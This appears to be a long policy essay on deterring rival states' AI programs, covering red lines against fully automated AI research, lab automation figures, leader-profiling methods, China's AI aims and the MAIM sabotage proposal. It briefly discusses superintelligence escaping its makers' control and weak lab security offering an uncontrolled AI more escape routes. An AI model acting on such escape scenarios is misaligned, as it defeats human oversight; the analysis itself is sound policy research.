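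The problem may be smaller in China. Arnold notes that leading Chinese firms have close ties to the government and must assist it when asked, so a threat addressed to the leadership in Beijing is more likely to reach the people who run the laboratories. The leadership may still not know everything those laboratories do.

A company is also an awkward target for deterrence. According to Strategic Command, states have territory and physical assets that an opponent can threaten, and established channels for receiving messages, while terrorist networks often lack both. An AI company has enormous assets in its data centers but usually has no established channel to a foreign government.

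The circumstances, Z, matter because they change what the adversary expects from holding back. A government that believes its rival is weeks from superintelligence has more to fear from waiting than the same government in a quiet year. A threat that works in peacetime may fail in a war that the adversary is losing and hopes AI will rescue. The most important condition to write down is probably whether the state making the threat observes the same limit. A leader who has to stop while the other side continues will expect restraint to end in defeat. (How each side could verify the other's limit is a separate problem.)

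### Whether outsiders could see the line

Abecassis sets out seven conditions for deterrence, three of which concern red lines. The adversary must be unable to commit the unwanted act without crossing the line, and the deterrer must be able to monitor the line and to communicate it clearly. He argues that fully automated research does badly on all three.

His first objection is that the line comes too late. A laboratory whose AI already writes software on its own may be a short step from full automation, which may itself be a short step from a decisive weapon. That would leave very little time for foreign spies to notice the change and for their government to respond. An adversary could also use "salami slicing", advancing in increments so small that none seems to justify a response. AI already speeds up AI research, and Abecassis expects the speedup to grow smoothly, with no obvious moment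 at which assistance becomes automation.

Setting the threshold earlier, at the abilities that make automation possible, doesn't solve this, because AI models' abilities tend to improve together. A company that trains a better programming model for its customers will probably also get a model that is better at AI research. Developers can't predict exactly how capable their next model will be, and a foreign government has to judge from a distance.

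The MAIM proposal's answer to the monitoring problem is that the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular because the threat depends on a line that the state can monitor, and the state can't monitor it until the threat has produced the inspections. Abecassis would rather draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers. He accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits.

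Arnold, a political scientist, focuses on the mistakes that poor visibility would cause. American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service might wrongly conclude that it is racing toward superintelligence, and this false positive could set off an attack. They might also overlook a powerful new model design, a false negative that could let China reach superintelligence first.

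He gives four reasons to expect such mistakes:

- Chips, data centers and computing power are unreliable guides to progress, because better algorithms can matter as much.
- A breakthrough could come faster than an intelligence service can detect and interpret it.
- The work is spread over many laboratories, at least a dozen of them in the United States.
- The spying needed to watch a rival looks much like the spying needed to steal from it, and either side might spread false information about its progress.

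The two kinds of mistake do not cost the same, which creates pressure to attack early. Let s be the probability that the rival has really crossed the line, M the cost of missing it and F the cost of a false alarm. If an attack would succeed, a leader who compares average costs will order it when sM is greater than (1 − s)F, or in other words when

**s > F / (M + F)**

If a leader rates the harm from a miss at 100 and from a false alarm at 10, he attacks once he thinks the probability that the threat is real is above 9 percent. If he expects a mistaken attack to start a serious conflict, and so rates the harm from a false alarm at 50, he waits until the probability is above 33 percent. These invented numbers show why a leader who believes that supremacy is at stake might act on weak evidence. Arnold adds that each side knows the other may reason like this, which gives both a reason to strike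 first.

Hendrycks and Khoja replied to both critics in September 2025. They wrote that most projections allow months or years between an intelligence recursion and superintelligence, which would leave plenty of time to respond. They also denied that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. Governments can clarify a vague line through continuing talks and, if those fail, through early and limited sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja consider the errors Arnold describes a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM.

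The last reply is fair, but it doesn't make the line any easier to see. The comparison with cyberattacks is weaker, because everyone notices when a power grid fails and only the victim's response is uncertain, whereas the deterrer may not know that a rival has automated its research. Strategic Command also warned that vagueness works best against cautious leaders, and a leader who believes he can win everything may treat it as permission. Neither side can be confident about timing, because nobody has yet observed a recursion.

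### The laboratories' measurements

When these essays appeared in 2025, outsiders had little evidence of how close a laboratory was to automating its research. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published their own figures.

OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of effort from agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours,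 and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary.

Anthropic uses a different method, which it described later that month in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its index grades research work on a scale designed by the research group Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where AI works without any human involvement. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26 percent of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, and none at AL5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic based the grades on internal records, including Slack messages.

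Even within one company, the apparent extent of automation depends on the measure used. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reported that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merged. In August, Anthropic estimated that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). A foreign analyst could use these numbers to argue that automation was nearly complete, a quarter complete or still modest.

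The figures also show a problem with Hendrycks's example of a red line, which was thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reported that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on research and engineering at any one time in August. That number, which a spy might be able to estimate, is already far above the thousands in the example. Whether the line has been crossed now depends on whether the research is fully automated, which an outsider can hardly check.

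OpenAI's account of its own restrictions supports Arnold's doubts about monitoring computing power. In August, OpenAI found signs that its model Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities and limited where staff could run it. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in the training workloads OpenAI analyzed. Researchers used the freed capacity for other models, so the total hardly changed. A foreign intelligence service that could measure only the total would have seen almost no change, even though OpenAI had sharply cut work on its most sensitive model.

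Outside reviewers have trouble even when a company cooperates. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey, and METR's earlier work had shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it.

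This evidence gives Hendrycks and Khoja some support on timing. Anthropic's index rose over six months, which is slow enough for a government to follow, and both companies report that people still direct the work. The evidence favors Abecassis and Arnold on visibility, since the public knows these things only because the companies chose to publish them. The companies might stop publishing, or skew their answers, if a foreign government announced that it would respond to a certain score with sabotage. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company, which would make its figures more trustworthy, though Beijing might still not trust them.

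### A red line written out

The most defensible wording combines a step that laboratories report they have not yet taken with a promise to observe the same limit. An American version might read:

> If the Chinese government orders or permits any laboratory under its authority to let AI systems choose the research, carry it out and deploy the resulting frontier model without human approval at each stage, the United States will act to stop the work. This applies in peacetime and in crisis, as long as the United States holds its own laboratories to the same limit.

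Beijing could issue the same statement with the names reversed. Either version has weak points in nearly every phrase:

- "Orders or permits" makes the government answerable for private firms. It may not know what they are doing, and if one has already crossed the line the threat becomes compellence.
- "Frontier model" has no fixed meaning. A compute limit would supply one, but a laboratory could stay below it with better algorithms or improve a smaller model after training.
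- "Without human approval at each stage" invites evasion, since a laboratory could employ someone to approve whatever the AI proposes. Only a person with access to its records and staff could tell the difference.
- The line may also come too late. A laboratory that automated 95 percent of its research would comply and could still gain much of the speed that made its rival afraid.
- "The same limit" requires Washington to restrain its own companies. After President Trump's rejection of new rules in September 2026, Beijing would have little reason to believe that it will.

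## Finding out what rival leaders want from AI

Whether a leader respects a red line depends on his decision calculus, which planners try to work out in the second step of Strategic Command's procedure. This is especially hard with rival AI programs, because "AI supremacy" can mean quite different things to different leaders.

### Profiles from a distance

Analysts can seldom interview an adversary, so they work from what he writes, says and does. In *The Operational Code of the Politburo*, Leites (1951) searched the writings of Lenin and Stalin for the rules that Bolsheviks thought a politician had to follow to be effective, leaving aside their major theories. Such a set of working rules is called an operational code. From a rule about when to retreat from a stronger enemy, for example, a planner could learn a good deal about which threats might work.

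In *The "Operational Code"*, the political scientist Alexander George (1967) adapted the approach to any leader by restating the issues Leites had studied as questions on which every political leader must form some belief. Some are philosophical, such as how far anyone can control events. Others concern the relationship between means and goals, such as how to handle risk. Faris traces the ideas behind tailored deterrence to the version George published in 1969.

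Jerrold Post, a psychiatrist who had profiled foreign leaders for the CIA, started from leaders' life histories. In December 1990, a month before the United States went to war with Iraq, he described Saddam Hussein to two committees of the House of Representatives. The National Research Council's *U.S. Air Force Strategic Deterrence Analytic Capabilities* (2014), a review of methods for studying deterrence, summarizes his testimony. Post diagnosed Saddam with "malignant narcissism," a hunger for glory combined with a paranoid outlook, no conscience and a readiness to use any violence that served his goals. Post thought that Saddam was sane, but that the people around him were afraid to tell him bad news.

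The most useful part of Post's profile for a planner was its account of when Saddam changed his mind. Saddam had given way to Iran over a disputed waterway and released the foreign hostages he took in 1990, but he backed down only when he could keep power and save face. Kuwait had brought him the attention he had wanted since childhood, and President Bush had publicly ruled out letting him save face. The profile implied that a military threat alone might not move him, and Iraqi troops were still in Kuwait when the January deadline passed.

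Other researchers score a leader's words. Margaret Hermann found that Saddam's distrust of others scored 0.68 during the Gulf War and 0.39 when he dealt with domestic politics. Peter Suedfeld found that Saddam acknowledged fewer sides of a question just before he invaded Kuwait and more after the invasion succeeded. Stephen Walker and two colleagues used a numerical version of the operational code to compare six of Saddam's speeches with those of 20 other world leaders. His attitude to risk was 1.71 standard deviations more cautious than their average.

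Saddam Hussein was cautious, but he still invaded Kuwait. The National Research Council's explanation is that he underestimated the danger. The American ambassador's message to him before the invasion contained no threat, he doubted that Saudi Arabia would admit American troops, and he thought Americans had little tolerance for casualties. Iraqi leaders expected some response, but Saddam badly underestimated its scale. A leader who takes the consequences of an action seriously can still go ahead if he thinks the worst of them are unlikely.

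Walker's group also concluded from the speech scores that Saddam would back down before a stronger opponent that had shown firm resolve. That prediction fits events poorly, because by January 1991 he faced such an opponent, with an army assembled in Saudi Arabia, and still kept his forces in Kuwait. Post's point about losing face explains his refusal to withdraw, which the scores alone do not.

### The Pentagon's decision matrix

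In 2007 Strategic Command sponsored a 120-day project to turn its theory of deterrence into something an ordinary planner could use. Well over a hundred people from government, industry and universities took part. As Chesser (2007), in *Deterrence in the 21st Century*, explains, they built a web application called the Deterrence Analysis and Planning Support Environment, or DAPSE. It takes the planner through a long questionnaire, or typology, under four headings:

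- Decision mode: who decides, and whether they weigh all their options, follow habit, learn by trial and error or defer to experts
- Capabilities: what the adversary could do, in military, economic and technical terms
- Context: the social, political and geographical conditions that limit or help him
- Interests: what he wants, as he himself would describe it

The team divided interests into abstract motives, such as a vision of justice, and concrete objectives, such as gaining territory. Planners can tie threats or rewards to objectives much more easily than to motives.

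The planner then builds a matrix. Each row is an outcome that pairs an action the adversary could take with a response he thinks the United States might make. Each column is one of the adversary's interests. The planner ranks the outcomes in each column, then adds up each outcome's ranks to see which one the adversary would prefer overall. If a change in one cell would alter the adversary's choice, the planner has found what the team calls an "influence lever". Finally, the planner tests the levers against evidence and expert opinion, chooses American actions, and runs those actions through the matrix again.

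The team initially weighted all interests equally because it expected little reliable information about their relative importance. This honestly reflects the uncertainty, but the choice of weights often determines the result. The team also acknowledged that its questionnaire had no sections on language or history, which are serious omissions for anyone studying China.

### How reliable the methods are

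The National Research Council endorsed these methods with many reservations. Its committee found that content analysis and leadership profiling have "the potential to help" planners tailor deterrence, provided they are combined with modeling, war games and other approaches, since no single method was enough. The committee also thought the Air Force had too few people trained to use any of them well.

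Researchers have long scored states' behavior on a scale from −10 for using force to +9 for reaching an agreement, with threats at −5 and promises at +5. Tests found the scoring reliable except among the strongest forms of cooperation. This weakness would matter to a government trying to judge whether a rival's offer on AI was a deep commitment or a polite gesture.

Judging what a leader values is hard. According to the National Research Council, costs and benefits are difficult to define and measure reliably, and a leader may not have stable preferences. Governments can also publish material intended to reassure or frighten. The council cited a review of war games, which concluded that players' predictions of a foreign leader's decisions were probably wrong, but that their analysis of the leader's beliefs and reasons was more credible.

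The committee's long worked example was Saddam, but most of the scoring appeared after his choices were already known, so it demonstrates the method more than it tests it. *Operational Codes in Foreign Policy*, a survey of the research since the 1940s, supports the committee's preference for combining methods, finding that qualitative analysis is the best check on quantitative results. It also distinguishes a leader's personal code from his party's ideology and the political culture around both. Xi Jinping's published speeches are mostly prepared texts, so word counts may measure the party's drafting style as much as his personal code.

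### Four meanings of AI supremacy

In DAPSE's terms, AI supremacy is an abstract motive, and the planner has to find the concrete objectives behind it. At least four are plausible, and leaders with different objectives would respond to different things.

A leader who wants AI to keep his regime in power would fear foreign powers that could use AI to overthrow him, but also AI at home that spreads forbidden ideas or escapes its makers' control. He would care about assurances that other states won't seek regime change, and about evidence that a reckless program could endanger his own rule.

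A leader may want AI to raise his country's standing among other states. The National Research Council cites France's nuclear force under Charles de Gaulle as a weapons program driven partly by ideas about what a great power should have. A leader with this motive might accept a limit that bound both sides equally but reject the same limit if accepting it marked his country as inferior. Public threats would be especially likely to harden his resistance.

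A leader interested in economic growth wants AI in factories, hospitals and offices. He has much to lose from sanctions, damaged data centers and lost trade, so the threat of them could deter him. He would also have little reason to object to a red line that did not restrict commercial AI.

The last objective is defensive. A leader may not much want to be first but fear that his rival will be. Threatening him confirms that fear. He needs convincing evidence that the rival has stopped.

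The matrix below shows how much depends on the mixture. In it, a leader chooses whether to cross the red line from the previous section by handing AI research over entirely to AI systems. The ranks are invented, and 4 is the best outcome in each column.

| Outcome as the leader sees it | Regime security | National rank | Growth | Not being overtaken | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides hold back | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 15 |
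| He holds back, the rival races | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| He races, the rival holds back | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| Both sides race | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

With equal weights, this leader holds back if he expects his rival to hold back (15 against 12) and races if he expects his rival to race (7 against 6). If growth counts twice as much as each of the other interests, he holds back even if his rival races (9 against 8). If national rank counts five times as much as each of the others, he races even if his rival holds back (28 against 27). Depending on the weights, the same four outcomes, ranked in the same way, can therefore describe a leader who needs reassurance, one who hardly needs deterring or one whom reassurance won't stop.

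### What Xi Jinping and his colleagues want

Chinese leaders' public statements on AI are mostly about economic growth, national standing and independence from foreign technology. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a goal of making the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. At a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, Xi called for self-reliance in advanced chips and basic software and for a strong focus on applications. He also said AI brings unprecedented risks.

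In August 2025, China's State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy, which set targets for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, across science, industry, consumption, public services and government. These targets are for how widely people use AI, and a country could meet them without building the world's most capable model. That October, the party leadership repeated the call for AI Plus in its recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan. It also asked for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in a list of technologies headed by integrated circuits.

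Leaders give up little by making speeches, so an analyst should look for decisions that required them to sacrifice something. In 2023 Chinese regulators required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and barred content that encourages the overthrow of the state. These rules impose costs and delays on companies, which the government accepted for the sake of political control. In 2024 the government set up a fund of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, for the semiconductor industry.

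China's decision about importing Nvidia's H20 AI chip may reveal the most about what its leaders want from AI. In the summer of 2025 the United States allowed Nvidia to resume selling the chip to China, but Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. A government that thought superintelligence was a year or two away would probably have taken every chip it could get. Beijing seems to have been more worried about depending on an American supplier, which suggests it expected a long competition. But officials may also have thought the H20 too weak to be worth the dependence, or hoped to bargain for a better chip.

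American observers disagree about whether Beijing is racing for superintelligence. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. The commission presented the effort as a race with China. Critics answered that it had given little evidence that China had such a program.

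In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to the development of AGI. This is some evidence that China is in a race to build it, but the Chinese phrase can also mean "general-purpose AI", and the leaders may have had products like ChatGPT in mind. Chinese companies are more explicit. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company's goal is AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described superintelligence as the ultimate aim. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years. These goals are only indirect evidence of what Xi wants, though Beijing has not stopped the companies from pursuing them.

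Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* observes that influential people in China seem more skeptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. It also suggests that Beijing may rely on following closely behind the United States. If Chinese laboratories can copy or steal each American advance quickly enough, the United States never gains a decisive lead, and China doesn't need to reach superintelligence first.

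A secret program would not appear in a State Council plan. It would still need many chips in one place, and China has fewer advanced chips than the United States. This shortage also weakens the case that Beijing is interested only in spreading the use of AI, since a government that can't win at the frontier has good reason to talk about applications instead. If the shortage explains the policy, better domestic chips could change it.

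On the public evidence, Chinese leaders' main aims in AI through 2025 were growth and self-reliance, and concern for regime security limited how companies could pursue them. There is little sign that Xi was trying to reach superintelligence before the Americans. He may think differently now, since most of this evidence predates the figures OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026 on how much of their research is done by AI. Beijing also agreed in September 2026 to hold talks with Washington about AI.

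American analysts risk mirror imaging, or assuming that rival leaders think as they do. Faris writes that John McCone, the CIA's director in 1962, blamed the misreading of events before the Cuban Missile Crisis on analysts who were "so convinced" that Moscow would avoid a confrontation that they dismissed signs to the contrary. Analysts would make a similar mistake today if they assumed that Xi expects the same things from AI as people in San Francisco do.

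Delaney gives about 70 percent odds that China would come to expect to be "near-totally disempowered" if the United States alone developed superintelligence. He thinks China would watch American progress closely and probably have months or years to notice the danger, though its leaders might find such futuristic speculation hard to take seriously, or trust their nuclear weapons to protect them. The 70 percent figure is one researcher's judgment. It also combines two of the four stakes, because Delaney counts both the fall of the Communist Party and the loss of China's status as a great power. An assurance that left the party in office would address only the first fear.

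### What Washington looks like from Beijing

A Chinese analyst who used the same method on the United States would easily find talk of dominance. In January 2025, President Trump signed an order that made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In July, he wrote in the opening pages of his administration's *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* that the United States must have "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In November, he launched the Genesis Mission, a federal program to use AI for scientific discovery, with an order that compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's.

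Many of the Action Plan's recommendations are commercial, though. They include faster permits for data centers, fewer regulations, wider use of AI in government and exports of American AI systems to friendly countries. The plan opens by arguing that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. This fits the goals of economic growth and national standing better than the goal of being first to build a single decisive AI system.

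Trump's decisions on chips also suggest that he doesn't believe the first country to build superintelligence would rule the others. In August 2025 he let Nvidia sell the H20 to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue, and in December he said he would allow sales of the stronger H200 for a 25 percent share. If he held that belief, he would be unlikely to let his main rival buy the means to build superintelligence. But supporters of the sales argued that they would keep China dependent on American technology, which would also give the United States a lasting advantage, so a cautious analyst in Beijing could attribute the sales to either greed or strategy.

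Trump's September 2026 statements against a slowdown are also ambiguous. A Chinese analyst could take his talk of a hoax to mean that he does not believe in superintelligence at all, and that by winning he means jobs, exports and prestige. Or he may believe in superintelligence and dismiss only the danger. The second reading is much worse for Beijing, because fear of losing control would not slow him down.

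DAPSE's questions about who decides would complicate the analysis further, because private companies choose what to build. Beijing could conclude that the president mainly wants growth and still fear what American companies are about to produce. The Pentagon's assurance to China in its 2026 strategy does little to ease that fear, because the Pentagon doesn't run the laboratories.

### Putin's remark

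In September 2017, Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever leads in AI will become "the ruler of the world". Writers often cite this as proof that he seeks supremacy, but he also said on the same occasion that it would be undesirable for anyone to gain a monopoly, and promised that Russia would share its knowledge if it led the field.

Putin made the remark once, in a talk to young people nine years ago. It suggests that he takes AI seriously as a source of power, but it isn't reliable evidence of how much he would sacrifice to get it. Russia's AI industry has stayed far smaller than America's or China's, so if Putin still believes what he said, he has more reason to fear someone else's lead than to expect his own. Delaney thinks sabotage could appeal to Russia more than to China because Russia cannot otherwise compete.

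### Telling ambition from fear

A leader who wants to dominate and a leader who fears being dominated would do many of the same things, such as buying chips, recruiting scientists, spying on foreign laboratories and making speeches about the importance of AI. These actions show that a leader cares about AI, but not why.

Chesser and her colleagues tell planners to judge a piece of evidence by how well it separates the competing explanations. Bayes's rule for updating probabilities makes the point exact. Suppose an analyst starts out thinking that each explanation is equally likely. If 90 percent of dominance-seekers and 90 percent of fearful leaders would build large data centers, then seeing the data centers leaves him at 50 percent. Suppose he also thinks that 80 percent of dominance-seekers would refuse an equal limit that both sides could check, but only 20 percent of fearful leaders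 would. A refusal would then raise the probability of a dominance-seeker to 80 percent. (These numbers are invented too.)

The best evidence of what a leader wants would come from how he behaves when his rival holds back. In the matrix above, the leader with equal weights and the one obsessed with rank both race when the rival races, and they behave differently only when the rival holds back. Neither Washington nor Beijing has held back long enough to show how the other would respond. OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 was too short and covered only some of one company's training.

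Until someone runs it, analysts have weaker signs to go on:

- Timing. A fearful leader should speed up after news of a rival's advance and relax after news of a setback. An ambitious one should keep going, or even speed up when he sees a chance to pull ahead.
- What he builds besides AI. Heavy spending on intelligence about foreign laboratories, on backups and on protected command systems suggests worry. Plans to use AI for disarming attacks or ultimatums suggest ambition.
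- Openness to inspection. A fearful leader has something to gain from mutual checks, although he may still refuse them if he thinks inspectors would find targets for sabotage.
- What officials tell one another. Internal orders and private conversations are worth more than speeches, as the captured Iraqi records showed, but governments rarely get them in time.

A leader can also be driven by both fear and ambition. One who began by fearing American supremacy may come to like the idea of supremacy for his own country, especially if its AI laboratories do better than he expected.

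### A profile of the Chinese leadership

The profile below organizes the public evidence in the format Strategic Command asks for. The adversary is China's leadership, and the act and conditions are those of the red line in the previous section, unless otherwise noted. High confidence means that statements match actions that required a sacrifice, moderate means that they match but have another plausible explanation, and low means that the entry is mostly inference.

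| Question | Assessment | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Xi, with a small group of party leaders. They can order a laboratory to stop. | High |
| What do they know about their laboratories? | Probably less than the companies' own managers do, and perhaps too little to notice a gradual crossing of the line. | Low |
| What do they mainly want from AI? | Wide use across the economy, with less dependence on foreign chips. | High for 2025, moderate for late 2026 |
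| Do they expect superintelligence soon? | Opinion is probably divided, with more doubt than in American AI companies. | Low |
| What would they gain by crossing the line? | Faster research and a chance to overtake the United States. The gain looks large only if they expect superintelligence. | Low |
| What costs would weigh with them? | AI that the party can't control, damage to scarce advanced chips, and lost trade. | Moderate |
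| What if they hold back and the United States does too? | An acceptable result. AI Plus could continue and China would not fall further behind. | Moderate |
| What if they hold back and the United States does not? | A loss of national rank and, if they believe in superintelligence, a danger to the regime. | Moderate |
| How do they treat risk? | Cautiously in regulating AI at home. How they would act if they thought they were losing a decisive race is unknown. | Low |
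| Are they ambitious or afraid? | The evidence fits a wish for rank and a fear of dependence about equally well. | Low |

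## Choosing threats against a rival AI program

Once planners have a profile of the adversary, they decide what to threaten. They have to ask whether the threat targets something this leader values, whether he would believe it, and how he would respond. Even a threat that would cause great damage can fail on any of these points.

### The options

The table below applies these questions to American threats against the Chinese leadership, using the profile in the previous section. Most of the entries are judgments rather than findings.

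| Threat | How it deters | What it touches | Would he believe it? | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment | Denial | The pace of AI work | Yes, because Washington already has such controls | More domestic production, smuggling, limits on mineral exports |
| Covert disruption of a project | Denial | The project | Probably, though Washington can't describe its methods without spoiling them | Better security, sabotage in return |
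| Open cyberattack | Denial, or punishment if the damage spreads | The project and any businesses that share its computers | Partly | Cyberattacks on American laboratories or infrastructure |
| Strikes on data centers | Denial | The project, scarce chips, national prestige | Doubtful, because both countries have nuclear weapons | Military retaliation |
| Economic sanctions | Punishment | Growth | Partly, because they would hurt Americans too | Sanctions in return |
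| Threats to party rule or the armed forces | Punishment | Probably what he values most | Doubtful | Preparations for war, a faster AI program |

The Carter administration's reasoning about Soviet leaders would favor the threat in the last row. But a leader who wants advanced AI because he fears that foreigners will overthrow him would take such a threat as proof that he needs the AI. Making that threat would also contradict the assurance to China in the Pentagon's 2026 strategy.

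Washington has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. These controls may slow Chinese AI, but a control already in force doesn't deter by itself, because the leader suffers from it whether or not he crosses the red line. To use chips as a deterrent, Washington would have to threaten tighter controls if he crosses the line and leave the present ones alone if he doesn't.

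China has shown that it can retaliate against economic pressure. In October 2025, shortly after the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, China announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, metals that many high-tech products need. Trump and Xi met at the end of the month, and both governments agreed to suspend the new measures for a year. A Chinese planner could reasonably conclude that economic threats work on the United States as well.

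A complete cutoff of chips could be more dangerous. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers simulating a contest over AI in Paris. When the American team blocked all chip exports to China, the moderator ruled that China had become more likely to invade Taiwan, which makes the world's most advanced chips. The ruling was one person's judgment in a game, but it is consistent with the 1941 oil embargo against Japan, which made waiting look worse to Japanese leaders.

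Denial through export controls also tends to weaken with time. Sytsma (2026) writes in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that once a developer has demonstrated an AI capability, the cost of reproducing it usually falls as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. A chip shortage that stops a Chinese laboratory this year might only inconvenience it two years later.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

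The best-known proposal for deterring AI programs relies mainly on sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (March 2025) named it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

Hendrycks and his co-authors start from the claim that a rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival whether or not the rival can control it. If the rival keeps control, it could overpower other states as the conquistadors overpowered the Aztecs. If it loses control, the AI endangers everyone. Other states therefore have a strong reason to stop the project, and they have the means, because AI projects are fairly easy to spy on and sabotage. A government considering a bid for supremacy would foresee this and expect its project to fail.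 They think the result would be a standoff in which no state dares to try.

The threatened response is an escalation ladder, a series of steps of increasing severity:

1. spying on the rival's project
2. covert sabotage, such as degrading the training of a model
3. open cyberattacks on data centers
4. physical attacks on data centers and the infrastructure they need
5. wider hostilities, including attacks on things unrelated to AI

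According to MIRI's Abecassis, such a ladder gives the target several chances to back down before the damage becomes serious, and lets the attacker find out whether a mild measure is enough before trying a harsher one.

Hendrycks and colleagues set several conditions for keeping the standoff stable. Each side should know that the other is ready to sabotage it and should understand the escalation ladder, so that neither mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Governments should build large data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and use talks and inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services. Governments should also keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes, which a threat of sabotage might not deter.

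The hardest condition for a government to accept is leaving its own AI projects vulnerable. Hendrycks and his colleagues reason that a heavily protected project would look like preparation for a breakout, much as a large missile defense once looked like preparation for a first strike. But weak security also makes theft easier and gives an AI system that its makers no longer control more ways to escape. American strategists are moving in the other direction. In the RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) call for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, so that it can withstand a crisis on the way to AGI.

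Hendrycks and his co-authors present MAIM as both a forecast and a policy. They call it the default, meaning that states will behave this way without a treaty once they understand their situation, but they also recommend it. Wildeford and Delaney complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that it is unclear which claim is being made. If MAIM describes what states will do anyway, a planner only has to keep the standoff from escalating out of control. Otherwise, his government has to build a threat that the rival currently has no reason to expect.

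MAIM is closer to McNamara's assured destruction than to tailored deterrence, because its threat is the same for everyone. Hendrycks and his co-authors assume that the prospect of losing the project would restrain any leader who might start one. But a leader who wants AI for economic growth may care little about a superintelligence project. One who wants it for national status may care more about who attacked him than about what he lost.

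There is good reason for this uniformity, but only while failure is nearly certain. A leader who is certain to fail gains nothing by trying, whatever his motives, so effective denial requires less knowledge of his mind than punishment does. If the project has one chance in three of surviving, a leader obsessed with rank may take the chance while one interested in growth may not, so planners would again need to study individual leaders.

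### Whether sabotage could stop a program

Abecassis doubts that sabotage could make failure nearly certain. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and restore a copy saved before the damage. Attacks on hardware would have to reach many machines of different makes, run by different organizations, and operators could limit the damage by switching off the power. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept making progress, though more slowly. Even physical strikes did not halt AI development in any game he had seen, but he admits the sample is small.

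Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raise the same doubt in a RAND paper. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates their view that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that the victim could rebuild data centers, move training elsewhere or put the work in hardened underground facilities.

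Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier AI is easier to disrupt than critics suppose. Security at most laboratories is lax, the largest data centers cost billions of dollars, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting against all of this would take so much time and money that the program would fall behind. On this view, the threat slows a rival even if no one carries it out, because the rival has to divert resources from research to defense.

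Part of the disagreement is over what the attacker has to destroy. Stopping a country's entire AI industry might require hundreds of successful attacks, while stopping one project in its last months might require only a few. But a company can quickly shift computing power between projects, as OpenAI did in August 2026. An attacker who disabled one site would have to expect the company to move its important work elsewhere and delay less important work.

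### What attacks on Iran's nuclear program achieved

When critics compare MAIM with the nuclear balance, Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it is more like the American effort to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons, because both rely on disrupting a project before it is complete. Iran also provides the best available evidence on how long such attacks delay a project.

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant in 2009 and 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. According to Abecassis, it probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In 2012 David Sanger reported in the New York Times that Obama administration officials estimated it had delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years, but that other experts were skeptical. The researcher Ivanka Barzashka argued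 in 2013 that Iran's enrichment capacity had kept growing during the attack and that the worm may have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses in its equipment.

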